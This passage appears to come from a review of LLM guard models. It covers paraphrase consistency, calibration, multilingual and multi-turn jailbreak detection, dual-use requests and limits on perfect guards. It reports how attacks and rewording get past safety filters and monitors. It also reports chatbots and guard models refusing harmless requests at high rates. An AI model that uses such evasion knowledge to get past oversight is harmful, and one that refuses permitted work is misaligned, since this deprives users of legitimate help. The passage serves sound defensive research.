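Using the average score as the training target can mislead the guard model. Suppose five paraphrases of a hateful answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The average is 0.52, so training would push the guard model to rate all five as safe, although it had rated three of them unsafe.

The alternative is a "skew-aware" target, which depends on whether the scores have a long tail on one side. The method converts the scores to the raw scale and finds their quartiles, where Q₂ is the median:

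skew = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

- If a few scores are unusually high, the target is low, for example the 25th percentile.
- If a few scores are unusually low, the target is high, for example the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is slightly below the middle, for example the 40th percentile.

In the example, the skew is about 0.85, which indicates a tail of high scores. The target is therefore 0.25, and all five paraphrases move towards "unsafe".

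This method works well when most of the scores are right. If the guard model had flagged only two of the five paraphrases as harmful, the method would choose a high target and train the model to miss the harm in all five.

Pinneri and Louizos compared the targets by flip rate and by accuracy on BeaverTails, a test with human safety labels. The accuracy changes are relative to the original accuracy.

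| Training target | Ambiguous flips, larger models | Ambiguous flips, smaller models | Accuracy change, larger models | Accuracy change, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.8% | 3.2% | −0.7% | −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6% | 12.0% | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | 31.7% | +2.8% | +2.4% |

The average gave the fewest flips but made the guard models less accurate because it pushed scores upwards. Some models no longer rated anything confidently unsafe. A guard model that calls everything safe never flips, but it also misses all unsafe content. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in training chatbots, where a simple penalty for inconsistency can make results more even by worsening the better case.

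With the skew-aware target, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, and accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points. This average gives each band equal weight, so the unsafe band counts for a third of it even if it contains very few answers. When the answers are instead divided at 0.5, the average flip rate across the six guard models fell from 68% to 45% for answers first rated unsafe, but rose from 1.6% to 2.6% for those first rated safe. The total number of flips would therefore rise if fewer than about 4% of answers were first rated unsafe.

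The team also tried styles that were absent from training, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English. Training reduced the flip rate in 14 of 18 comparisons, including all six for confidently unsafe answers. The rate rose in the other four, three of which involved confidently safe answers. For Granite Guardian 8B, flips among confidently safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Even the 18.9% before training was far above the 0.06% for ordinary paraphrases, so a confidently safe verdict is stable only when the new wording is fairly conventional.

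While consistency training teaches a guard model that different words can have the same meaning, *HaloGuard 1.0* uses training pairs to teach it that similar words can express different intents. For each kind of harmful request, its developers generated a harmless one with the same topic and similar vocabulary. A guard model that relies on alarming words will get one of the two wrong.

### What calibration can and can't fix

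Pinneri and Louizos found that consistency training also improved calibration for four of the six guard models, meaning their confidence better matched how often they were right. The calibration error of Llama Guard 3 1B fell from 0.283 to 0.185. But the error rose for both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated, from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger. The paper's summary reports an improvement of up to 40%, but the largest in its detailed results is 35%.

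Developers can also improve calibration without retraining by using temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a positive constant T. With T = 5, a safety score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, which is less confident but still below 0.5. The division never changes a raw score's sign, so with a threshold of 0.5 this method can't change a verdict or remove a flip.

Scaling a classifier's scores to improve calibration can appear to reduce verdict flips when researchers count them by confidence band. After scaling, ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous band fell from 50% to 3%, but only because many answers had moved into that band from the confident ones. Better calibration is still useful to a provider that sends uncertain cases to a second check, because more of the doubtful verdicts will have uncertain scores.

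### Rewording the rules

For guard models that read a written policy at run time, the policy's wording also matters. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with general-purpose models that judge records of AI agents' actions. They rewrote a safety policy in several ways, and three people confirmed that each version kept the original meaning.

The models sometimes changed their verdicts even when nothing had changed. GPT-5.4-mini gave conflicting verdicts in 6.8% of comparisons between repeated runs of the same prompt. Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted this background rate:

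excess flips = flips after rewording − flips when repeating the same prompt

The rate of excess flips was only 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and between 3.5% and 7.6% for the three other small models. Moving the policy's exceptions to a separate section at the front caused the most excess flips for three of the four small models, including 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For Gemini-3-Flash, changing the sentence structure had the largest effect, at 10.4%. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips.

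The models did respond to the policy's content. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, all but one of them from unsafe to safe. The models ranked differently on a second policy, with GPT-5.4-mini going from the fewest excess flips among the small models to the most. A company that rewords its policy should therefore test the new version, even if the rules are the same. Dedicated guard models may behave differently from the general-purpose models in this study.

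*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI judges also became less reliable on answers from models other than the one used to validate them, partly because of differences in language. In some cases, the judges did little better than chance.

### Other languages

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports these results for its two guard models:

| Language group | Safe prompts wrongly flagged, 0.8B | Harmful prompts missed, 0.8B | Safe prompts wrongly flagged, 4B |
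|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% |

The smaller model wrongly flags about two-thirds of safe prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The paper gives two such rates for English, 4.3% in its text and 22.1% elsewhere, so it is unclear how the other language groups compare with English. If 22.1% is correct, the model does about as well in Arabic script or Chinese as in English.

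The developers attribute the gap to a low share of harmful training examples in the two weakest groups, Indic languages (28.7%) and Southeast Asian languages (30.1%). Their data doesn't fit this explanation, because the share is even lower for the European, East Asian and Arabic-script groups, which have far fewer false alarms.

These are error rates for groups of prompts, so they don't measure how often translation changes the verdict on a particular text. Measuring that requires reliably checking that the translation kept the original meaning, which can be hard. In a trial with Amharic, a further review found the translations of 30 harmful prompts accurate, but the automatic checker had rejected 29 of them.

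### Conversations with several turns

A filter that checks each message separately may miss meaning that is spread across a conversation, but checking the whole conversation at once doesn't necessarily help. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 2,400 conversations. ShieldGemma missed 83.5% of the malicious conversations when it checked each one as a whole and 77.5% when it checked one message at a time. Checking one message at a time also nearly doubled the false alarm rate, from 10.0% to 19.6%, partly because every extra message is another chance to flag something harmless.

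Results on machine-written conversations can be too optimistic. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) set six guard models to stop 5% of harmless conversations. On a dataset with human-written attacks, the models let harmful answers through in 31% to 48% of malicious conversations. WildGuard missed 35% of these, compared with 6% and 24% on two machine-written datasets.

The choice of guard model matters too. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), two small guard models separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly on machine-written tests. On human-written conversations, Qwen3Guard still scored the harmful conversation higher in 99.7% of harmful-harmless pairs, but Llama Guard 3 did so in only 69.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

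Classifiers designed for whole conversations may do better. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built at the security company Zscaler, that summarises each message and then looks for patterns across the messages. On 14,038 conversations, its F1 was 0.94, which was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, and its false positive rate was half that of Opus.

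Harmful tasks for AI agents are even harder to detect, because every step can look like ordinary work. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four guard models the instructions for 2,653 harmful tasks. The models flagged fewer than 5% of the first steps and at most 27% of the complete lists of steps.

### Whether value scores or knowledge graphs would help

A knowledge graph could make verdicts more consistent, because two descriptions of the same substance should lead to the same stored facts. But the filter must first extract the right terms from each description, and a mistake there could change the verdict. Value scores have a similar weakness, since a small change of wording might lead a model to confuse two neighbouring values.

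R2-Guard, Kang and Li's system of linked rules, caught far fewer harmful requests after automated methods reworded them, but that result alone doesn't show whether the rules made verdicts more or less likely to change. A direct test would give the same paraphrases to the same guard models with and without the rules or the graph, then compare how often the verdicts change.

### What a formal guarantee covers

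Tests can only sample the ways of wording a text, so some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier flags everything in a region of harmful content. They defined the region using the numbers that reach the classifier's final layer, rather than as a set of texts. They ran 10,000 known toxic examples through the classifier and recorded the list of these numbers for each one. The region is a box around those lists, with a lowest value l and a highest value u for each position in the list.

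The final layer multiplies each number by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a harm score. The lowest total anywhere in the box is:

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

If z_min gives a harm score above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, suppose the classifier scores two numbers with weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. If the first number ranges from 0.5 to 2 and the second from −1 to 0.6, then z_min = 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The lowest harm score is about 0.60, so the classifier flags every point at a threshold of 0.5. If one unusual example extends the first range down to 0.1, z_min falls to −0.4 and the lowest score to about 0.40, so the classifier no longer flags every point.

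Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers they had trained themselves, and every box failed. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of similar examples, and those failed too. A failed box contains a point that the classifier would miss, but that point might not correspond to any real text. Some misses were real, because a few toxic examples scored as low as 0.002. Any box containing one of these examples was bound to fail, and running the classifier on the examples would have revealed the problem.

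The team also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag:

| Classifier | Distribution flagged | Toxic test examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% |

The Llama-based classifier caught all 100 toxic test examples but had a lower certified share than GPT-2, which missed 15. The certified share is therefore a poor guide to which classifier catches more toxic examples. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its certified share to 100%, but BERT then wrongly flagged 59 of 100 harmless examples.

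The proof covers only the final layer and the kinds of harm in the 10,000 examples. The earlier layers turn words into the numbers that reach the final layer, so a paraphrase of a toxic text could still land outside the region.

Conf-Guard offers a statistical guarantee for whole conversations instead. The provider collects malicious conversations and chooses a threshold that stops enough of them in time. With 60 example conversations, guaranteeing that the filter will stop at least 90% of attacks requires a threshold that stops at least 55 of the examples (0.9 × 61 = 54.9, rounded up). The guarantee holds on average if new attacks come from the same source as the examples. Skilled testers still find gaps in strong filters, and a new attack method would break that assumption. When Zhang and colleagues tested the system on kinds of attack missing from the examples, the guarantee held in most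 cases but not all.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a filter that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. On the human-written attacks, Conf-Guard missed 19.8% when it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, so catching 90% would mean stopping more harmless ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a separate study of phishing filters, uses related statistics to limit false alarms instead. It notes that this kind of calibration chooses a threshold but doesn't improve how well the scores separate harmful from harmless texts.

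A guarantee can also depend on the scores that rewording changes. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that checks an answer piece by piece, rewrites the pieces a guard model flags, and calculates an upper limit on the remaining risk. The paper defines risk as 1 minus the guard model's safety score. By that definition, the two polite refusals at the start of this section would have risks of 0.02 and 0.59.

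## Why borderline requests resist classification

Three different problems make requests borderline, and only one of them is a fault in the classifier. A harmless request can contain alarming words. A dual-use request, meaning one that is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, can be safe or dangerous depending on who sends it. And competent people can disagree about whether a text is harmful at all. The household-chemicals company might receive all three:

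| Problem | Invented request | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | How do I kill the mould in my shower? | A better reading of the text |
| Dual use | Which cleaning products give off dangerous fumes when mixed? | Facts about the sender |
| Disagreement | Write a cruel joke about my flatmate's cooking. | A choice between people's standards |

### Harmless requests with alarming words

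*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about how to stop a computer program. The text alone is enough for a classifier to judge the request correctly, so flagging it is a mistake.

*XSTest* (2023), an early test of mistaken refusals, has 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to resemble dangerous ones. It attributed chatbots' refusals to lexical overfitting, or overreacting to particular words. One version of Llama 2 called a question about how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" and didn't answer it.

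*OR-Bench* (2024) made the test much larger. Its developers generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, had a model rewrite each one five ways, and kept about 80,000 rewrites that an automatic moderator judged safe. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of them and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. A harder subset of about 1,000 contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on that subset partly reflect how its prompts were chosen.

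Both tests began as tests of chatbots, but researchers now use them on guard models too. *PGuard* (2026), published in November, reports the share of harmless texts that several guard models flagged:

| Guard model | XSTest requests | OR-Bench requests | WildChat requests | XSTest answers | OR-Bench answers | WildChat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 1.1% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
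| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.7% | 0.3% | 10.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 15.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 12.9% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 3.9% |

These rates are far below those of the early chatbots, but the guard models rank differently on the two tests. YuFeng-XGuard has the lowest rate on OR-Bench and the second highest on XSTest. Three of the four also flagged a larger share of ordinary WildChat requests than of the requests in either test. WildChat contains real conversations, so some of those flags may be correct, but a good score on trick questions is a poor guide to how often a guard model will flag ordinary requests.

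A guard model that raises few false alarms can still miss many harmful requests. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested 15 guard models on Russian requests, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology. The models wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of the harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged only 2% but missed 43% of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard-8B wrongly flagged 3% and missed 8%. The team's own model did slightly better, at 2% and 5%, but the team had used this test during development.

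Qwen3Guard's developers, like HaloGuard's, used pairs in training, matching a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake so that the model wouldn't treat the word "make" as a warning sign. However, Wu and colleagues found that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged a much larger share of safe texts than the share of unsafe texts they missed.

### Why reading the text can't settle dual use

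Suppose 1,000 people send an AI system the same question about dangerous fumes, and 5 of them mean harm. A filter that reads only the text cannot tell these senders apart. If it blocks the question, it also turns away the 995 people who mean no harm, and if it allows the question, it lets the other 5 through.

Deciding at random doesn't help. If the filter blocks each request with probability β, the expected number of errors is:

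995β + 5(1 − β) = 5 + 990β

The number of errors is lowest when β is 0, which gives the same 5 errors as letting everyone through. A larger model or more training data can't reduce that number, because the missing fact isn't in the text.

The same reasoning gives the least possible error for a whole service. Let P(x) be the share of all requests that have the text x, and let q(x) be the share of people sending x who mean harm. The best verdict for each text is wrong about the smaller group, so the lowest achievable error rate is:

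E_min = Σ P(x) · min(q(x), 1 − q(x)), summed over all texts x

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Here it is for 10,000 invented requests:

| Request | Number sent | Share meaning harm | Best verdict | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does vinegar remove limescale? | 7,900 | 0% | Pass | 0 |
| Which products give off dangerous fumes when mixed? | 2,000 | 0.5% | Pass | 10 |
| How can I make my flatmate ill with a cleaning product? | 100 | 90% | Block | 10 |

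The lowest possible error rate is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The 10 people wrongly blocked in the last row might be novelists or people making a bad joke.

If both kinds of error count equally, it is better to let the fumes question through, but a provider may consider a miss much worse than a mistaken block. For the original 1,000 people, blocking is better only if a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a mistaken block, since 995 / 5 = 199. Anthropic's safety margin is a choice of this kind. It changes which group bears the errors but does not remove the conflict between the two groups.

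A provider can remove these errors from its statistics by banning the subject for everyone. Every block is then correct under the policy, but the 995 honest people still don't get an answer. It is also very hard to estimate q, because people who mean harm have good reason to hide their intent.

Providers resolve this conflict differently. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave chatbots biology research prompts in three tiers, including a benign one, and ran each prompt five times. With the standard framing, refusal rates were 97.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 80.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.6% for Mistral Large 3, and 0% for DeepSeek R1. Dual use can't explain all of Anthropic's refusals, because Opus also refused the benign prompts 91.7% of the time. That tier has only 12 prompts, so the exact figure is uncertain. Refusals also sometimes depended heavily on the framing. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from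 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing.

### When competent people disagree

Competent raters would disagree about some texts even if they knew everything about the sender. If 40% of them call a joke harmful and 60% call it harmless, at least 40% will disagree with any single verdict. This minimum share has the same form as before, min(a, 1 − a), where a is the share of raters who call the text harmful.

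*Paved with True Intents* (2026) measured agreement between raters on difficult prompts, chosen from those a strong guard model had misclassified. On 225 prompts with several ratings each, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55. If the raters called half the prompts harmful, two of them would agree about 78% of the time. Raters would probably agree more often on ordinary requests. The labels were still useful for training, since replacing a public dataset's original labels with the new ones raised a model's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811.

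Some disagreement comes from mistakes or vague instructions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human raters with three language models that had read a detailed constitution. When judging intent in conversations about non-violent crime, the human raters were not unanimous in about 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for the models. For harassment, the rates were much closer, at 4.3% and 3.8%. The study also examined 91 conversations where the human majority disagreed with the model majority, and found two recurring kinds of mistake by the human raters. A detailed document can therefore remove some of the inconsistency. But agreement among models doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share a mistake.

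Other disagreement reflects what people value or have experienced. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, raters considered the types of harm that matched their own experience of disability the most serious. Agreement on whether chatbot answers were harmful averaged a kappa of only 0.31, and it was 0.09 for answers expressing pity. A fifth rater settled the disputed cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. Those verdicts were treated as correct, although another rater might have divided the cases differently. Raters also disagreed about images in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), where people from 30 demographic groups judged 1,000 generated images and had an agreement score of 0.24.

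DICES-350 is a collection of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used it to show that demographic groups differ systematically in their safety priorities, and that a majority vote can hide some of their views. But *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that most of the conversations are not polarised, meaning that raters do not form strongly opposed camps. Scattered disagreement can come from inattention or uncertainty as well as from different values.

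Disagreements between policies also affect test results. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents the guard model LR-Guard. One version wrongly flagged 4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but 40% of the prompts labelled safe in Aegis 2.0, a dataset with a different policy. A version trained on Aegis 2.0 wrongly flagged only 16% of those prompts, although it missed more of the unsafe ones. So many of the first version's "false positives" were probably prompts on which the two policies disagree.

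### Adding a middle label

One remedy is to add a third label to "safe" and "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that labels content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. The provider can treat this content as unsafe by using strict mode or as safe by using loose mode.

The team had few examples of controversial texts, so it used disagreements between models to find more:

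1. Divide the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one is strict and the other lenient.
3. Have both models label B, and mark a text as controversial if they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The paper contradicts itself about which proportions make a model strict, but the method only requires the two models to lean in opposite directions.

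The label "controversial" therefore marks texts near the boundary between two models, which are not necessarily the texts people disagree about. If both models confidently classify a dual-use question as safe, it never gets the label, even if a few of the people asking it mean harm.

The label helps when the provider chooses the right mode. These are the F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version in the team's experiment:

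| Test of requests | Without the middle label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Aegis | 86.1% | 90.9% | 75.3% |

Choosing the wrong mode is worse than having no middle label. The team's headline average for the 8-billion-parameter version, 90.0% over seven English tests of requests, uses whichever mode scored higher on each test. Using either mode throughout would lower the average to about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%. A provider can get the benefit only by testing both modes on examples labelled under its own policy.

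The middle label can also send a text to a second check or to a person, which takes time. DeepKnown-Guard goes further and uses four risk levels, each with a different response.

### An adjustable risk score

A classifier with three labels allows only two levels of strictness. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to rate severity from 0 to 100, so a provider can choose any threshold. It suggests 20 for a strict service, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one.

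FlexGuard's score should rise with severity, whereas an ordinary classifier's score mostly reflects confidence. A guard model can be 99% sure that a mild insult breaks a rule, and raising the threshold enough to allow the insult would then also allow worse texts. To teach FlexGuard severity, its developers had a language model score training examples against written descriptions of five levels, from benign to extreme. They adjusted any scores that conflicted with the original labels, then rewarded FlexGuard for predicting scores close to the adjusted ones.

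The team also built a test, FlexBench, in which the correct verdict changes with the strictness setting. Half of its 2,000 requests are benign, and the rest are divided equally among the other four levels. These are the F1 scores on requests, with a calculated baseline in the last row:

| System | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, thresholds tuned on examples | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
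| Qwen3Guard-8B, thresholds tuned on examples | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5, given instructions for each setting | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, thresholds tuned on examples | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |

FlexGuard is barely ahead of Qwen3Guard at the strict setting but leads by 11 points at the loose one. Qwen3Guard's score drops partly because the share of unsafe requests in the test falls from 50% to 25% as the setting loosens, which makes a high F1 harder to achieve. FlexGuard's score drops much less under the same change, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same five-level scheme that defines the test. On five public tests of requests with fixed labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0%, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode.

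The severity scores are uncertain. Even after the adjustment, the language model that produced them matched human judgments on 72% of requests and 65% of answers. Ding and colleagues tested only English. FlexGuard also takes extra computation because it generates its reasoning as well as a score.

An adjustable score works well when services agree about which texts are worse and differ only in how much they tolerate. It doesn't help when people disagree about the order, such as whether a blasphemous joke is worse than a violent one. It also doesn't solve the dual-use problem. The fumes question gets the same score for all 1,000 senders, so changing the threshold only determines whether the filter wrongly blocks 995 of them or misses the other 5.

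### Judging the answer instead of the request

A request that looks dangerous may still lead to a safe answer. The Qwen3Guard Technical Report found that benchmarks disagree more about requests than about answers. It suggests that some benchmarks label a borderline request safe because the model may handle it well, while others label it unsafe because of the risk in the request itself.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, built a check called OutGuard for chatbots that accept images as well as text. It reads the main model's internal activations while the model responds, to predict whether the answer will be harmful. In the training data, a dangerous request counted as harmful only if the model gave harmful help, and as safe if the model refused or gave a warning. Five language models voted on these labels. OutGuard has a small classifier for each layer of the main model, keeps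 the ones that perform well on validation examples, and takes a majority vote among them.

Li and Zhan also retrained an earlier system, LoD, on the same data and labels. This helps to separate the effect of judging answers from that of OutGuard's design. The results for the chatbot LLaVA 1.6 are:

| Check | Safe cases blocked, familiar data | Safe cases blocked, new data | Harmful answers missed, familiar data | Harmful answers missed, new data | XSTest prompts blocked |
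|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LoD | 62.5% | 82.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| LoD retrained on OutGuard's labels | 11.2% | 27.9% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 70.8% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% | 20.8% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 58.4% |

Most of the reduction in over-blocking came from retraining, which suggests that the labels matter more than the design. However, the retrained system also had the advantage of being tested on data similar to its training data. OutGuard is still far too strict for ordinary use. It blocked more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts after the team added generated images to them, and it blocked 63% with a second chatbot.

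The guard models in the *PGuard* comparison offer better evidence for judging answers instead of requests. Qwen3Guard flagged an average of 10.3% of harmless requests on XSTest and OR-Bench but 1.6% of the answers. PolyGuard was an exception, flagging more answers than requests on XSTest. Judging the answer would also avoid much of the damage in the medical benchmark, where an input check replaced good answers with stock refusals.

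The main drawback is that the chatbot has to start answering before the result can be checked. OutGuard took about 0.2 seconds per case and added 1.4 gigabytes of memory to the 13.2 that LLaVA already needed. The method also does little to solve the problem of dual use, because an accurate list of dangerous combinations is equally useful to a careful parent and a poisoner. It doesn't settle disagreement between people either. *DisaBench*'s raters agreed less about answers than about prompts, although the study used different measures for the two.

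### Finding out more about the user

Dual use is the one problem that facts about the sender could solve. If the filter also receives some context y, such as a verified occupation, the least possible error becomes:

E_min = Σ P(x, y) · min(q(x, y), 1 − q(x, y)), summed over all combinations of text and context

The filter's lowest possible error with context y cannot be higher than its lowest possible error without it, because the filter could always ignore y. How much the context lowers the error depends on how well it separates the two groups.

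Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people who ask about fumes can prove that they work in chemical safety, and that all 5 people who mean harm are among the other 100. A provider that previously blocked everyone can now answer the 900 and block the rest. It still blocks all 5 but wrongly blocks only 95 harmless people instead of 995. However, if one of the 5 obtains a verified account, that person gets the answer.

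The provider has to collect evidence about 900 honest people to stop 5 others, and then has to protect those records. The 95 honest people without proof still get no answer, a problem that existing vetted access programmes share.

Telling a chatbot who is asking is easy but unreliable, since anyone can make the same claim. It can also make the chatbot refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models used for criminal-law work refused more harmless requests when the prompt stated a legal authority. It cites a similar result from cybersecurity, where explicit authorisation increased refusals. This may be because words like "authorised" often occur near dangerous subjects in training data.

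Personal details can influence refusals even when they shouldn't matter. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) added social and demographic personas to prompts and found that Google's Gemma 2 9B wrongly refused 13.2% of requests to judge offensiveness. Later Llama and Qwen models refused less often than earlier ones, but later Gemma models refused more often. The paper tested chatbots, so a classifier trained to use verified context might do better. A provider would need to check that the context reduces errors without treating some groups of honest users worse than others.

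### What the impossibility theorem proves

Even a filter that knew everything about its users would face a mathematical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that no perfect guard exists for certain policies. The paper defines a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

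The theorem assumes that the language model can produce any finite text, given some prompt and some sequence of random choices. Under that assumption, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text is forbidden.

One direction is simple, because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose a perfect guard exists and someone wants to know whether a text w is forbidden:

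1. Run the language model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces w. The search must end, because the model can produce any text.
2. Give the guard that prompt and w.
3. The guard's verdict is the answer, because the guard is perfect.

These steps work for every text, so they form a program that decides the policy. A perfect guard is therefore impossible if no program can decide the policy.

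If a policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted texts.

A guard can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases because the list is decidable, but a rule against computer programs that ever perform a harmful action is undecidable. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and then delete the user's files. It is harmful only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary calculation ends.

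The theorem doesn't fully apply to a chatbot with a maximum answer length, because it has only finitely many possible outputs. A complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect guard in principle. But the list could be too long to construct in practice, and for an undecidable policy no single method can construct it for every length limit.

Amer and colleagues also stress that the theorem sets no minimum on how often errors occur in practice. For any given model, some finite set of texts accounts for at least 99.9% of its output. A guard that passed only the permitted texts in that set would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. It would still be wrong about infinitely many texts, but those almost never appear. A low average error rate is less reassuring when an attacker can search for texts the guard gets wrong.

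The least-error argument is more directly relevant to the fumes question. It applies to a single short sentence and to a filter with unlimited computing power, and it gives a definite number of errors. The theorem treats each text as forbidden or permitted for everybody, so it doesn't account for who is asking.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy based on meaning or effect should state an acceptable error rate, the conditions of use and the kind of attacker it assumes. They also note that a rule against an AI agent performing a particular action can be enforced exactly if a monitor can observe and stop every action, because the monitor can block the forbidden action without having to predict it from the text.
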